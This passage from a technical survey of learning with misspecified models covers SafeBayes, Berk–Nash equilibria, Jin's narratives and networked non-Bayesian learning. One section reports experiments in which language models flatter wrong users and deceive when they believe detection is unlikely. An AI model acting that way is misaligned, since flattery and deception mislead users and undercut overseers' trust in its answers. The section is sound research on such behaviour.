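The exact form of coarsening changes nothing either, because ideal data drawn from N(0, 5) are equally likely to resemble the observed data whichever claim the agent attaches to them. SafeBayes gives every power the same score here and breaks ties by choosing the largest, which is 1, so the agent returns to Bayes' rule. Adding hypotheses does not help, since each rule still treats A and B alike and preserves the ratio between them.

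Yang and Zhu would class this comparison as good because belief does not change. That is reasonable when two hypotheses imply the same distribution of data, but A and B imply different distributions. Discounting can only reduce the weight of evidence contained in the likelihoods, and the likelihoods are the same for A and B.

The underreacting agent can do more if it changes its list of hypotheses. Suppose it records lengths in narrow bins and considers five simple hypotheses, that all the beetles come from N(−4, 1), N(−2, 1), N(0, 1), N(2, 1) or N(4, 1). A Bayesian with this list becomes certain of N(0, 1) whether A or B is true. The underreacting agent's belief settles at 1/2 on N(−2, 1) and 1/2 on N(2, 1) if A is true, and at 1/8 on N(−4, 1), 3/4 on N(0, 1) and 1/8 on N(4, 1) if B is true. These weights match the shares of the varieties, so anyone who compared them with the two claims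 could tell which was right. The agent has in effect fitted a mixture with five components, and the new models are what separate A from B.

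## From 2016: agents whose choices produce their evidence

The coins and beetles in the earlier examples behaved the same way whatever the agent believed about them. But a doctor learns how well a drug works only by prescribing it, and a shop learns how a price affects sales only by charging it. In such cases, the agent's beliefs determine its actions, and its actions determine the data it uses to update those beliefs. An agent with a wrong model may therefore settle on actions whose results make the model look right.

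Economists had studied such cases one at a time since the 1970s. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014; final version 2016) provided a general framework.

### A best fit that depends on behaviour

Each action x now has its own data law pₓ, and each parameter value θ gives its own model qₓ for the results of that action. If the agent takes action x a share s(x) of the time, the best fit is the parameter value that minimises a weighted KL divergence:

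weighted divergence of θ = Σ s(x) × D( pₓ ‖ qₓ )

Errors about an action count more the more often the agent takes it, and errors about an action the agent never takes do not count. When the share of the time spent on each action converges, belief concentrates on the hypotheses that fit best at those shares, as in Berk's theorem.

A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour together with a belief that meets two conditions:

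- The behaviour is the best available to the agent, given the belief.
- The belief puts all its weight on parameter values that minimise the weighted divergence, with the shares taken from that same behaviour.

Nash equilibrium replaces the second condition with the requirement that beliefs be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under mild conditions on the models, every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to one of these equilibria.

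### A doctor who settles on the worse drug

Suppose drug X cures 60 per cent of patients and drug Y cures 80 per cent. A doctor believes that the drugs work in opposite ways, so that if X cures a share θ of patients, Y cures 1 − θ. No value of θ is right for both drugs, because the doctor's model requires the cure rates to add up to 1 and the true rates add up to 1.4. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) includes a model of the same form.

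A doctor who prescribes only X arrives at θ = 0.6 and concludes that Y would cure 40 per cent of patients. X looks better, so the doctor keeps prescribing it, and 60 per cent of patients keep recovering, as the model predicts. Prescribing only Y is also an equilibrium, with θ = 0.2, and there 80 per cent of patients recover instead of 60.

If a share s of the patients receive X, the best fit is

θ = 0.6 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s)

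because the doctor counts each failure of Y as evidence for X. This exceeds one half, so that X looks better, when s is above three quarters. Now let the doctor start from a uniform prior over θ, always prescribe the drug that looks better, and toss a coin when the two look equal. X looks better whenever its cures plus Y's failures outnumber its failures plus Y's cures. That lead follows a random walk, and in about 23 per cent of runs the doctor ends up prescribing X forever.

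Caring more about future patients would not help. In the doctor's model, patients on X and Y are equally informative about θ, so the doctor never has a reason to prescribe the drug that currently looks worse.

Suppose a hospital requires that every tenth patient be given Y. The best fit moves only to 0.56, so a doctor who favoured X still does. The doctor would come to favour Y only if more than a quarter of the patients received it. At 0.56, the doctor's model predicts that Y cures 44 per cent of patients, while it actually cures 80 per cent. Comparing the predicted cure rate with the observed one would probably reveal the error within twenty patients on Y, but updating by Bayes' rule does not include that comparison.

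### Wrong beliefs that survive constant experiment

The doctor is short of data about Y, but Esponda and Pouzo also give an example in which the agent has plenty of data about everything. It is based on a story told by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A teacher praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Each performance is in fact an independent draw from a standard Gaussian, and nothing the teacher says has any effect. But the teacher believes that the next performance will equal the last one plus an effect of praise or of criticism.

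A bad performance is usually followed by a better one because most performances are better than a bad one. Criticising bad performances therefore seems to help, and praising good ones seems to do harm. Suppose a teacher wants good performances but is embarrassed to criticise an above-average one, with a penalty of twice its distance above the average. In equilibrium, the teacher praises only the top 19 per cent of performances. Criticism then appears to raise the next performance by 0.33 standard deviations, and praise appears to lower it by 1.43. The teacher regularly uses both but never discovers the mistake. If the teacher's model had one more parameter, for the effect of the last performance, the teacher would learn that neither praise nor criticism has any effect.

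A wrong model can also lead to the right action. Suppose a worker faces a progressive tax, under which the rate on each extra pound rises with income, but believes that rate is constant. If the worker fits a straight line with a free intercept to past tax bills, its slope equals the average rate on an extra pound at the worker's usual income. The best choice of effort depends only on that rate, so the worker chooses optimally despite being wrong about the shape of the tax. If the worker instead forces the line through zero, its slope is the average tax rate (tax divided by income), which is lower, and the worker works too hard.

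Esponda and Pouzo take the agent's wrong model as given. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) examines when agents with such models could persist in a population, and compares the payoffs that different agents actually earn.

### When behaviour settles and when it cycles

An equilibrium describes where behaviour ends up if it converges, but behaviour need not converge. If the cure rates are instead 30 per cent for X and 40 per cent for Y, a doctor who prescribes only X learns θ = 0.3, expects Y to cure 70 per cent, and switches. After prescribing only Y, the doctor learns θ = 0.6 and switches back.

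Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, found a way to follow such an agent by tracking how often it has taken each action so far. After t choices, the next one changes an action's share by

change in share = ( c − old share ) / (t + 1)

where c is 1 if the agent takes the action and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that belief stays close to the best fits for the current shares even if the shares never settle. The shares alone then determine, nearly enough, what the agent does next. Over long periods they follow a differential equation in which they drift toward whatever action currently looks best.

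For the doctor with two poor drugs, the share of patients on X drifts to one third, where θ is 0.5 and the drugs look equally good. The doctor keeps switching forever, but the proportions and the belief both converge. The belief is still wrong about both drugs, since the doctor expects half the patients to recover and little more than a third do.

With the original cure rates of 60 and 80 per cent, the drugs look equally good when three quarters of patients receive X. This is also an equilibrium, but any small departure from it grows. Esponda and colleagues show that an agent converges to such an equilibrium with probability zero.

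Their most general positive result covers models described by a single number between 0 and 1. If the best fit is always unique and some technical conditions hold, belief converges with probability one, though the action may not. The action also converges if higher beliefs lead to higher actions, higher actions lead to higher beliefs, and small changes in belief would not upset the candidate equilibria. One example is a buyer of goods of unknown quality, who attracts better goods by offering more and so comes to think more highly of them.

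With three actions, even the proportions in which the agent chooses them can cycle forever. In one example, the agent does not realise that its action affects the outcome, and the results of each action make the next one look best, with the third leading back to the first. Each further choice changes the proportions less than the one before, so each cycle takes longer than the last by a roughly constant factor.

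Esponda and Pouzo's example of behaviour that never settles is a seller with two possible prices. The seller sells 34 units on average at a price of 2, and 2 units at a price of 10. It believes that sales fall along a straight line as the price rises, but it considers only slopes between 3 and 3.5 units, which are all too shallow. After a long spell at the low price, its best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the high price, for revenue of 100 instead of 68. It tries the high price, earns about 20, and returns to the low one. If it always picks the price that looks better, the share of periods at the low price converges to 35/36, because the occasional poor sales at the high price are then just enough to make the two prices look equally profitable.

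When both drugs are poor, neither is an equilibrium on its own, yet the doctor keeps returning to each. Xu and colleagues describe such behaviour with Berk–Nash rationalizability, which Esponda and Pouzo developed later. We start with all the actions and keep only those that would be the best choice under some best-fitting belief the agent could form from a mix of the remaining actions. We repeat this until no more actions are removed. If the agent's belief tracks the best fits, every action it keeps taking in the long run survives. Both poor drugs survive because the data from each make the other look better. If X cured 40 per cent of patients and Y 80, only Y would survive.

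### Whether experiments can separate the hypotheses

An agent comparing two hypotheses can ask which experiment would distinguish them. If, under some experiment, the true hypothesis has its unique best fit and the other hypothesis has a different model, enough repetitions of that experiment will favour the true one, as they would for an agent that only observes.

This can help even the Gaussian agent that could not tell two beetle varieties (A) from three (B) because it fitted N(0, 5) to both. Suppose the agent sets a trap that admits only beetles longer than average. For each claim, it works out which lengths the trap would catch and fits a new Gaussian to them. The fits are now N(2.02, 0.93) under A and N(1.60, 2.45) under B. Both are still wrong, because the trap cuts the distribution off sharply at the mean, but they now differ, so the agent can tell A from B. Each trapped beetle adds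 about 0.21 nats in favour of A if A is true, and about 0.42 in favour of B if B is true. Starting from even odds, the agent typically needs 22 beetles to reach 100 to 1 if A is true, and 11 if B is true.

A second agent sets the same trap but uses N(0, 5) as its complete description of the population under both claims. It predicts that the trap will catch the upper half of N(0, 5), whether A or B is true. Its predictions under the two claims are also identical for any other trap or any other way of choosing which beetles to measure. So no plan of experiments can change this agent's odds, even if each experiment is chosen based on earlier results.

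The two agents differ in what they remember about their hypotheses. The first goes back to the claim about varieties each time and derives a new model from it, while the second has discarded the claim and kept only the Gaussian. To tell A and B apart, the second agent would need an experiment on something other than length, such as breeding, and likelihoods for the results that differ between the two hypotheses.

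The second agent also has no reason to look for such an experiment among those it can already model. It can calculate in advance that it expects none of them to move its belief at all, so it would not accept even a small loss to run one. The same is true of an agent that is certain of one parameter value. As Jin notes, such a belief never changes whatever the agent observes, so the agent can repeat the action that looks best.

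An agent that is still unsure may find it worthwhile to experiment, especially if it is patient. Esponda and colleagues point out that a patient agent might try actions that an impatient one would not, and so escape some Berk–Nash equilibria. But a patient agent's beliefs may fail to converge even where an impatient agent's do, according to a 2017 result by Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack that Jin cites.

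### Which explanation the agent comes to hold

Sometimes several explanations fit the agent's data equally well and no experiment has separated them. Jin's paper of October 2026, the source of the earlier example of the worker with a stagnant career, gives a formula that predicts which one the agent will believe. Jin calls these explanations narratives, and each consists of coincidences, meaning equations that the parameters must satisfy exactly. In the worker's case, one narrative was that ability is zero, and the other was that ability and circumstances both equal a number d.

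A coincidence has robustness ρ if violating it by a small amount z raises the divergence in proportion to z^(2ρ). In the simplest cases Jin gives each narrative the coefficient

λ = ½ × ( 1/ρ₁ + 1/ρ₂ + … )

with one term for each coincidence. After t observations, the odds of one narrative over another grow roughly like t raised to the difference between their coefficients, in favour of the smaller one. In the worker's case every coincidence has robustness 1, so λ is ½ for zero ability and 1 for its rival, which is why the odds of zero ability grew like √t. If a slight mismatch between ability, circumstances and d mattered much less, so that both of the rival's coincidences had robustness 3, its λ would fall to ⅓ and the worker would blame circumstances.

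The favoured narrative is no more likely to be true than the other, since both predict the same data. A small misspecification can also change which one is favoured. Jin adds a third measure of success whose true average is slightly positive, while the worker's model allows only zero or negative averages. In a version where the worker would otherwise blame circumstances, any positive average leads the worker to believe they have zero ability, even though the set of best-fitting explanations is unchanged.

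In the beetle example, suppose there are two varieties and the agent's model allows up to five, all with the correct Gaussian shape apart from a cut-off at extreme sizes. The agent can treat each surplus variety as absent, which adds ½ to λ, or as a duplicate of a real one, which adds ¼ for each trait it measures. An agent that measures only length comes to believe that all five varieties exist but form two groups, with the varieties in each group looking identical. With two traits, both explanations add the same amount to λ. With three or more, the agent correctly concludes that the surplus varieties are absent.

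Jin then lets the worker choose actions. An action is a singular equilibrium if it is best under some belief confined to the narratives with the smallest λ, given the data that the action produces. Jin proves that if an agent settles on one action, that action must be a singular equilibrium, which rules out some Berk–Nash equilibria.

Suppose that in each period the worker can stay in her present job or pay 0.1 to work in another. She believes that circumstances must reach 0.8 for her ability to pay off in the present job, but only 0.4 in the other. In fact, neither job yields anything on average. While working in the other job, she could explain her results by ability and circumstances of exactly 0.4 each. She would then expect to lose 0.16 per period in the old job but only 0.1 in the new one, so she would pay to move. Nothing she observes there contradicts this explanation, and her choice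 is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But zero ability also fits the results, and it requires only one exact value instead of two. Her belief drifts toward zero ability, which makes moving a waste of 0.1, and she goes back to the old job.

If there is no singular equilibrium, the agent never settles. This can happen even when the true parameters are among those it considers. In Jin's example, a scientist believes that scientific ability makes someone a bad manager. After poor research results, she gradually comes to believe that she has no scientific ability, which makes management attractive. As a manager, she learns her true ability and returns to research, where she again comes to believe that she has none. This does not contradict theorems like Doob's, because they allow exceptions and the true parameters here are among them.

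### Language models as misspecified learners

In February 2026, Xu and colleagues applied Berk–Nash rationalizability to language models, which often agree with users who are wrong. They reused the model of the doctor, replacing the two drugs with agreeing and honest answers, and the cure with a rater's approval. They assume the language model cannot treat agreement and honesty as separate qualities, so it takes their approval rates to be θ and 1 − θ. Honesty is then the only lasting behaviour if raters approve honest answers more than half the time and agreeing ones less than half. To test this, they had systems from six model families, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 Nano, make 50 choices in a row, showing them the last ten choices and rewards each time. The systems mostly chose honesty where the theory predicts it. Results varied widely when both answers usually earned a reward, and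 switching was most frequent when both rarely did. These results match the predictions, but a simple habit of repeating an answer after a reward and changing it after a failure would also produce them. The experiment recorded choices and did not measure what the systems believed about approval.

In a second test, an honest action earned 10 points, while a deceptive one earned 100 if it succeeded and lost 100 if it was detected. Honesty earns more on average once the chance of detection exceeds 45 per cent. Xu and colleagues used the prompt to give each system a range of beliefs about that chance. Systems with a very low range deceived almost every time, even as detection approached certainty, and those with a very high range almost never did, even when detection was impossible. Systems with a range from 10 to 60 per cent deceived less as the risk rose but often did not stop. The theory allows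 both actions for that group, so almost any rate of deception would have been consistent with it. The results for the other two groups show that a prompt can outweigh the outcomes a system observes over 50 choices. They are weaker evidence about why language models deceive or flatter in ordinary use, because the experimenters supplied the restricted beliefs that, according to the theory, training would produce.

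## From 2019: agents that learn their likelihoods from data

Most of the agents in the earlier examples derived their likelihoods from a claim about beetles or drugs. A sensor that sorts passing vehicles into types usually has no such claim, and must estimate its likelihoods from labelled recordings of each type. In 2019 James Hare, César Uribe, Lance Kaplan and Ali Jadbabaie began to publish a method for networks of such agents. The method handles a shortage of examples well, but not a family that is too simple for the data. One of their experiments, from 2020, includes two hypotheses that no number of examples could separate.

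### Pooling beliefs in a network

Each agent in the network receives its own observations and holds a belief in every hypothesis. In each round it takes a weighted geometric average of its neighbours' beliefs, counting itself as a neighbour, and multiplies the result by the likelihood of its own new observation:

new belief in A ∝ likelihood of the observation under A × (first neighbour's belief)^w₁ × (second neighbour's belief)^w₂ × …

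The weights w add up to one. In log odds, this is the averaging scheme that Scala and colleagues analysed, except that here each agent averages first and then updates. Researchers call this non-Bayesian social learning, because a fully Bayesian agent would have to work out from each neighbour's belief what that neighbour had seen and heard. The agents exchange only beliefs, and none of them needs the others' raw data or a map of the network.

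Suppose that messages can travel between any two of the K agents, directly or through others, and that the weights other agents give to each agent also add up to one. Every observation then ends up with equal influence on everyone. If agent i has data law pᵢ and models aᵢ and bᵢ, each agent's log odds in favour of A grow in the long run by

(1/K) × the sum over agents of ( D(pᵢ‖bᵢ) − D(pᵢ‖aᵢ) )

per round. Agents can therefore make up for each other's blind spots. If only one agent in ten can tell A from B, all ten learn the answer, at a tenth of the speed that agent would reach alone. But if every agent has the same model for A as for B, every term in the sum is zero.

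### An agent that trusts its fits

The simplest way to learn a likelihood is to fit a model to the training examples and treat the fit as exact. In the museum example, suppose one drawer holds N beetles from population A and another holds N from population B. With unlimited specimens, the agent would fit the same normal distribution to both, with mean 0 and variance 5, but with only N from each, the fits differ by chance. The sample means typically differ by about 3.2/√N and the sample variances by about 9.2/√N.

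Suppose that N is 1,000 and the agent's fits are N(0.05, 5.1) for A and N(−0.07, 5.3) for B. The fit for A is closer to the new beetles' distribution by 0.00095 nats per beetle. After 1,000 new beetles, the log odds for A have risen by about 1, which is less than their random scatter. After 100,000, they have risen by about 95, with a scatter of less than 20, and the agent is certain of A. It would be just as certain of A if B were true, because the new beetles would have the same mean and variance.

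The fits generally differ by about 1/√N, and the divergence depends on the square of the difference, so each new beetle adds on the order of 1/N to the log odds. After many more than N observations, the agent becomes certain of one hypothesis, and the noise in its training data determines which one. Larger drawers delay this certainty but do not prevent it.

The noise favours A, because A has lower kurtosis than B and its sample variances therefore scatter less. A's fit is closer in about 64 per cent of pairs of drawers, so even if B is true, the agent is more likely to become certain of A than of B. Pooling makes this worse. If a hundred agents each have their own pair of drawers of the same size, their chance errors largely cancel while A's advantage remains, and the network becomes certain of A in more than 99 per cent of cases, whichever hypothesis is true.

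Trusting a fit is much less dangerous when the best fits really differ. Suppose an agent estimates the heads rates of two coins, actually 0.6 and 0.5, from 100 tosses of each, and then watches the first coin for a very long time. In about 14 per cent of cases, it concludes that it is watching the second coin. With 1,000 training tosses of each, this happens in fewer than one case in 100,000. For A and B, once the drawers are large, making them larger does not change the error rate.

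### The uncertain likelihood ratio

Hare, Uribe and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models*, replaced the exact likelihood with one that reflects how much training data the agent has. For a hypothesis with training data r, they defined the uncertain likelihood ratio

Λ = P(observations | r) / P(observations | no training data)

Both probabilities are averages of the family's likelihood over its parameters, weighted by the agent's posterior after training in the numerator and by a vague prior in the denominator. Λ is above one if the training examples have improved the prediction of the new observations, as they should if both come from the same source, and below one if they have made it worse.

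The agents start with a belief of one in every hypothesis and pool their beliefs geometrically, as before, but multiply by the latest change in Λ instead of a likelihood. They do not rescale their beliefs to sum to one, so a belief can be any positive number. Hare and colleagues avoid rescaling because it makes comparisons unfair between hypotheses with different amounts of training data. In one of their examples, the true hypothesis had 45 training observations and a false one had 100 to 1,250. A rescaled posterior ended up higher for the false one, even though each training set matched its own hypothesis perfectly.

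As observations accumulate, the numerator and denominator both come to rely on the same parameter φ*, the best fit to the observations. New observations then stop changing the ratio, which approaches a finite limit:

Λ → (density at φ* after training) / (density at φ* before training)

For a coin with a uniform prior, the limit is N + 1 times the probability that N tosses of the coin now being observed would produce the training result. If that coin's heads rate is 0.6, the limits are

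| Training tosses | Trained on exactly 60% heads | Trained on exactly 50% heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 0.00000003 |

The agent chooses a threshold above one, say 2. It accepts a hypothesis whose belief is at least 2, rejects one whose belief is below ½, and stays unsure about the rest. After ten training tosses it accepts both rates, because so few tosses can't rule out either. After 100 it is unsure about the 50 per cent rate, and after 1,000 it rejects that rate. With unlimited training data and observations, the belief goes to infinity for every hypothesis whose best fit is φ* and to zero for all others.

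Belief in a wrong heads rate shrinks exponentially, but belief in the correct rate grows much more slowly. An agent that knows the rate exactly reaches a belief of only about 26 after 1,000 tosses and 800 after a million. One agent with contrary evidence can therefore outweigh any number of agents whose evidence fits. Hare and colleagues conclude that agents with exact models can reject a hypothesis outright, but can otherwise say only that it is consistent with the data so far.

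They also tried pooling with an arithmetic average. This ruled out false hypotheses more slowly, and with limited training data the final beliefs depended on the order of the observations. In one run with 20 agents and a true heads rate of 0.6, the belief in a false rate of 0.55 could end above one.

Hare, Uribe and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Gaussian Uncertain Models*, derived the formula for Gaussians with unknown mean and variance. They simulated networks of 10 to 30 agents comparing a true variance of 2 with a false one of 2.5. With at most 100 training examples per hypothesis, the beliefs stayed near 1. With thousands of examples, belief in the true variance ended higher and belief in the false one lower.

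Their formula also keeps the agent with two drawers from becoming falsely certain. With their prior and the same 1,000 beetles per drawer, the agent's belief settles at about 1,200 in A and 470 in B. Their ratio stays below 3 to 1 however many new beetles arrive, whereas it exceeded 10⁴⁰ to 1 for the agent that trusted its fits. But both beliefs are far above one, so the agent accepts both claims, whichever of A and B is true.

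### Four agents and three hypotheses

The same thing happened in an experiment in *A General Framework for Distributed Inference with Uncertain Models* (Hare, Uribe and colleagues, 2020). The paper extends the method to every family that has a fixed list of sufficient statistics and meets some smoothness conditions. The family can be wrong, provided it contains a unique best fit to each data distribution.

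In the experiment, four agents stand in a ring, and each listens to itself and one neighbour. Every observation is a point in the plane. There are three data laws, Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃, and the hypotheses differ in who would see which:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis (true) | Q₁ | Q₁ | Q₁ | Q₁ |
| Second hypothesis | Q₁ | Q₂ | Q₁ | Q₁ |
| Third hypothesis | Q₁ | Q₁ | Q₃ | Q₁ |

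Only agent 2 can find evidence against the second hypothesis, and only agent 3 against the third, so the other agents depend on them. Hare and colleagues drew the size of each training set at random from one of five ranges: 1 to 500 samples, 500 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and unlimited. They ran each version ten times with new observations.

They first drew the data from Gaussians centred on zero, with variances of 1, 1.1 and 1.5 in each direction, so that the agents' family was correct. With exact models, the log odds of the first hypothesis over the second grow by only 0.0011 nats per round, because agent 2's evidence is weak and the network divides it by four. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 4,200 rounds. With up to 1,000 training samples, belief in the second hypothesis rose to its limit, and the agents could not rule it out. With more samples, it rose to a peak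 and then declined, though with 1,000 to 10,000 samples it could still end above one. With unlimited training data, belief in both false hypotheses fell toward zero, and belief in the true one kept growing.

In the second version, each data distribution was a mixture of four Gaussians, but the agents still fitted a single Gaussian. The first two mixtures had the same mean and covariance, so moment matching gave them the same fit. The agents could not tell these two hypotheses apart with any amount of training data, and they accepted both.

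The network did not help, because no agent's fitted models for the two hypotheses differed. Agents 1, 3 and 4 would see the same data under either hypothesis. Agent 2's data had different distributions under the two, Q₁ and Q₂, but the agent had fitted the same Gaussian to both. The theorem that such a network learns the truth does not apply here, because it assumes that, for each false hypothesis, at least one agent's fitted model rules it out.

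Accepting both hypotheses is better than becoming certain of one by chance, and the test was only meant to show which hypotheses are consistent with the data. Still, more training data made the false acceptance stronger. With unlimited training data, the agents' belief in the second hypothesis grows without bound, just as their belief in the true one does. Anyone who treats a belief far above one as confirmation will therefore be confident that the second hypothesis is true when it is false.

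### Replacing the Gaussian with a grid

Hare and colleagues then gave the agents histograms. They divided the square from −3 to 3 on each axis into equal cells, extended the outer cells to infinity, and had each agent count the training samples in each cell. They tried grids of 2 × 2, 4 × 4, 8 × 8 and 16 × 16.

The coarsest grid failed to distinguish the truth from either rival. It records only which quadrant a point falls in, and very different patterns can fill the quadrants equally. For example, four equally common clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, could lie at the corners of a square, 2 units from the centre. If the sides of the square are parallel to the axes, each quadrant holds a quarter of the points. Turning the square by 45 degrees changes neither these shares nor the mean and covariance. On a 4 × 4 grid, however, the turn reduces the share of points in the four central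 cells from 32 to 16 per cent.

In the experiment, the finer grids separated the first two hypotheses, but the third was harder to reject. With a 4 × 4 grid and finite training data, belief in it ended above one or close to one. An 8 × 8 grid let the agents reject it when they had more than 1,000 training samples per hypothesis, but a 16 × 16 grid required even more.

The limit formula explains why a grid can be too fine. For a hypothesis that matches the observations, the agent's belief grows roughly like N^((c − 1)/2), where N is the number of training samples and c the number of cells. For a mismatched hypothesis, this growth competes with an exponential decline. If all the cells are equally common and the agent has 1,024 training samples, the average limits for a matching hypothesis are

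| Cells | Training samples per cell | Log of the belief in a matching hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 7 |
| 16 | 64 | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 63 |
| 256 | 4 | 106 |

Suppose a false hypothesis differs from the observations by 0.05 nats per training sample, which subtracts about 51 nats in all. On its own, an agent with 16 cells would reject the hypothesis, since 25 − 51 is well below zero. An agent with 64 cells would accept it, unless the finer grid also revealed a larger mismatch. Rejection in the network requires a still larger mismatch, because agents 1, 2 and 4 have matching data under the third hypothesis, and the gains in their beliefs count against agent 3's evidence. All four gains grow only with the logarithm of N, while the mismatch penalty grows with N itself, so with enough training data agent 3's evidence outweighs the gains.

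The agents can reduce this problem by comparing hypotheses with each other. If two hypotheses have equally large training sets, dividing one belief by the other cancels most of the gain. But this gives up what Hare and colleagues wanted most, the ability to judge each hypothesis separately, whatever the size of its training set.

They called their work on grids preliminary and left the main design questions open. These included how to choose the number of cells, given the rates at which the agents would wrongly accept or reject hypotheses, and whether the cells should be equal or follow the pattern of the training data. They also wanted error bounds that an agent could use to judge whether it needed more training data before deciding.

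### Learning the comparison directly

An agent choosing between two hypotheses needs only a score for how much each observation favours one over the other, not a model of each. Bordignon, Vlaski and colleagues (2021) built a method on this idea in *Learning from Heterogeneous Data Based on Social Interactions over Graphs* and called it social machine learning. They object that uncertain models still require the agent to choose a mathematically convenient family, even when it has little idea what the likelihoods look like, as with images or video.

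In their method, each agent first trains a classifier, such as a neural network, on labelled examples of the two classes. If each class has the same number of examples, an ideal classifier's log odds for an observation equal the log-likelihood ratio. The agents then stop training, observe unlabelled data, and pool their accumulated scores as if they were true log-likelihood ratios. Agents may observe different things, such as colour video and infrared images of the same street.

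The network learns the truth even from inaccurate scores, provided the weighted average of the agents' expected scores is positive when the first class is true and negative when the second is. For the beetles, an agent could score +1 for each length more than 1 millimetre from the mean and −2 for each length within it. The average score is then +0.53 if A is true and −0.54 if B is true. Neither number is the correct weight of evidence, so the agent's confidence will be wrong, but the agent will still become certain of the right hypothesis. Bordignon and colleagues prove that trained classifiers learn consistently with high probability, and that a badly trained agent can rely on better neighbours. They demonstrate the method on images of handwritten digits, where accuracy keeps improving as more unlabelled images arrive.

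A classifier can also fail to tell A from B, as a Gaussian does. Suppose it computes its score as a weighted sum of a constant, x and x², and chooses the weights by logistic regression, the standard way to fit such a score to labelled examples. With the best weights, the classifier's error multiplied by each of the three terms averages to zero. A and B have the same average x and x², so with equal numbers of examples all the best weights are zero, and every beetle scores zero. With a finite training set, chance differences between the drawers give the classifier small nonzero weights. Adding up its scores over many new beetles then produces the same false certainty as trusting the fitted Gaussians. A more flexible classifier, or one also given x⁴, can separate A from B.

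### Sharing interpretations

In these networks the agents share their beliefs but not their likelihoods. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, study agents who share both. They call an agent's likelihoods its interpretation of the hypotheses, meaning what it expects to see if each is true. In each round the agents pool interpretations over one network and beliefs over another, both by geometric averages, and then update their beliefs on their own data. The agents never adjust an interpretation to fit the data.

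The agents' interpretations converge to a common one, which depends on their starting points and on each agent's influence in the first network. Beliefs then concentrate on the hypothesis that best explains the pooled data under this common interpretation, with each agent's data weighted by its influence in the second network. In the long run, the population behaves like a single agent with one data distribution and one set of likelihoods.

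In their running example, 70 per cent of people in each of two communities have been vaccinated. Suppose that in both, 40 per cent of severe cases occur among the vaccinated, so the vaccine works. The first community expects that share to be 30 per cent if the vaccine is effective and 70 per cent if it is not, and it correctly concludes that the vaccine works. The second expects 5 per cent if the vaccine is effective and 80 per cent if it is not. Under those expectations, each vaccinated case is 16 times as likely if the vaccine is ineffective, while each unvaccinated case is only about 5 times as likely if it is effective, so the second community concludes that the vaccine does not work.

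If the first community dominates the exchange of interpretations and the second dominates the exchange of beliefs, sharing interpretations keeps everyone from reaching the wrong answer. If the roles are swapped, sharing interpretations leads everyone to the wrong answer, even though sharing beliefs alone would have led them to the right one. When every agent starts with an exactly correct interpretation of the true hypothesis for its own data, sharing interpretations can't help, and it can do harm if the agents' data differ, because one common interpretation cannot fit every agent's data.

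Sharing interpretations does not separate same-fit hypotheses either. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that if every agent starts with the same likelihoods for two hypotheses, no agent's odds between them ever become more extreme than the most extreme odds anyone held at the start. This is true for any data, whether or not the agents share interpretations. For example, if no beetle collector starts with odds beyond 9 to 1 between A and B, none will ever go beyond 9 to 1.

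One collector with better likelihoods is enough to change that. Suppose ten collectors with equal influence record only whether each length is within 1 millimetre of the mean. Nine of them use N(0, 5) to calculate the chance of this under both claims, and the tenth knows the true chances, which are 16 per cent under A and 51 per cent under B. Everyone's log odds in favour of the truth then grow by about 0.03 nats per round, whether they share only their beliefs or their interpretations as well.

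Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides contrast their fixed interpretations with models that agents estimate from data. They call misspecification in estimated models "transient rather than permanent", because evidence can in principle correct the model. This is right for errors in the parameters. In the first version of the 2020 experiment, which used Gaussian data, more training data brought the agents' estimated means and variances closer to the true ones, and the false hypotheses became easier to reject.

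In the second version, more training data also corrected the means and covariances, but the agents kept fitting a single Gaussian to four clusters. The extra data made the first two hypotheses harder to tell apart, because their best fits were identical and the chance differences between their estimated fits shrank like 1/√N. The grid removed the confusion because it changed the family. This kind of misspecification is transient only if the agent expands its family as data accumulate, for example by adding cells.
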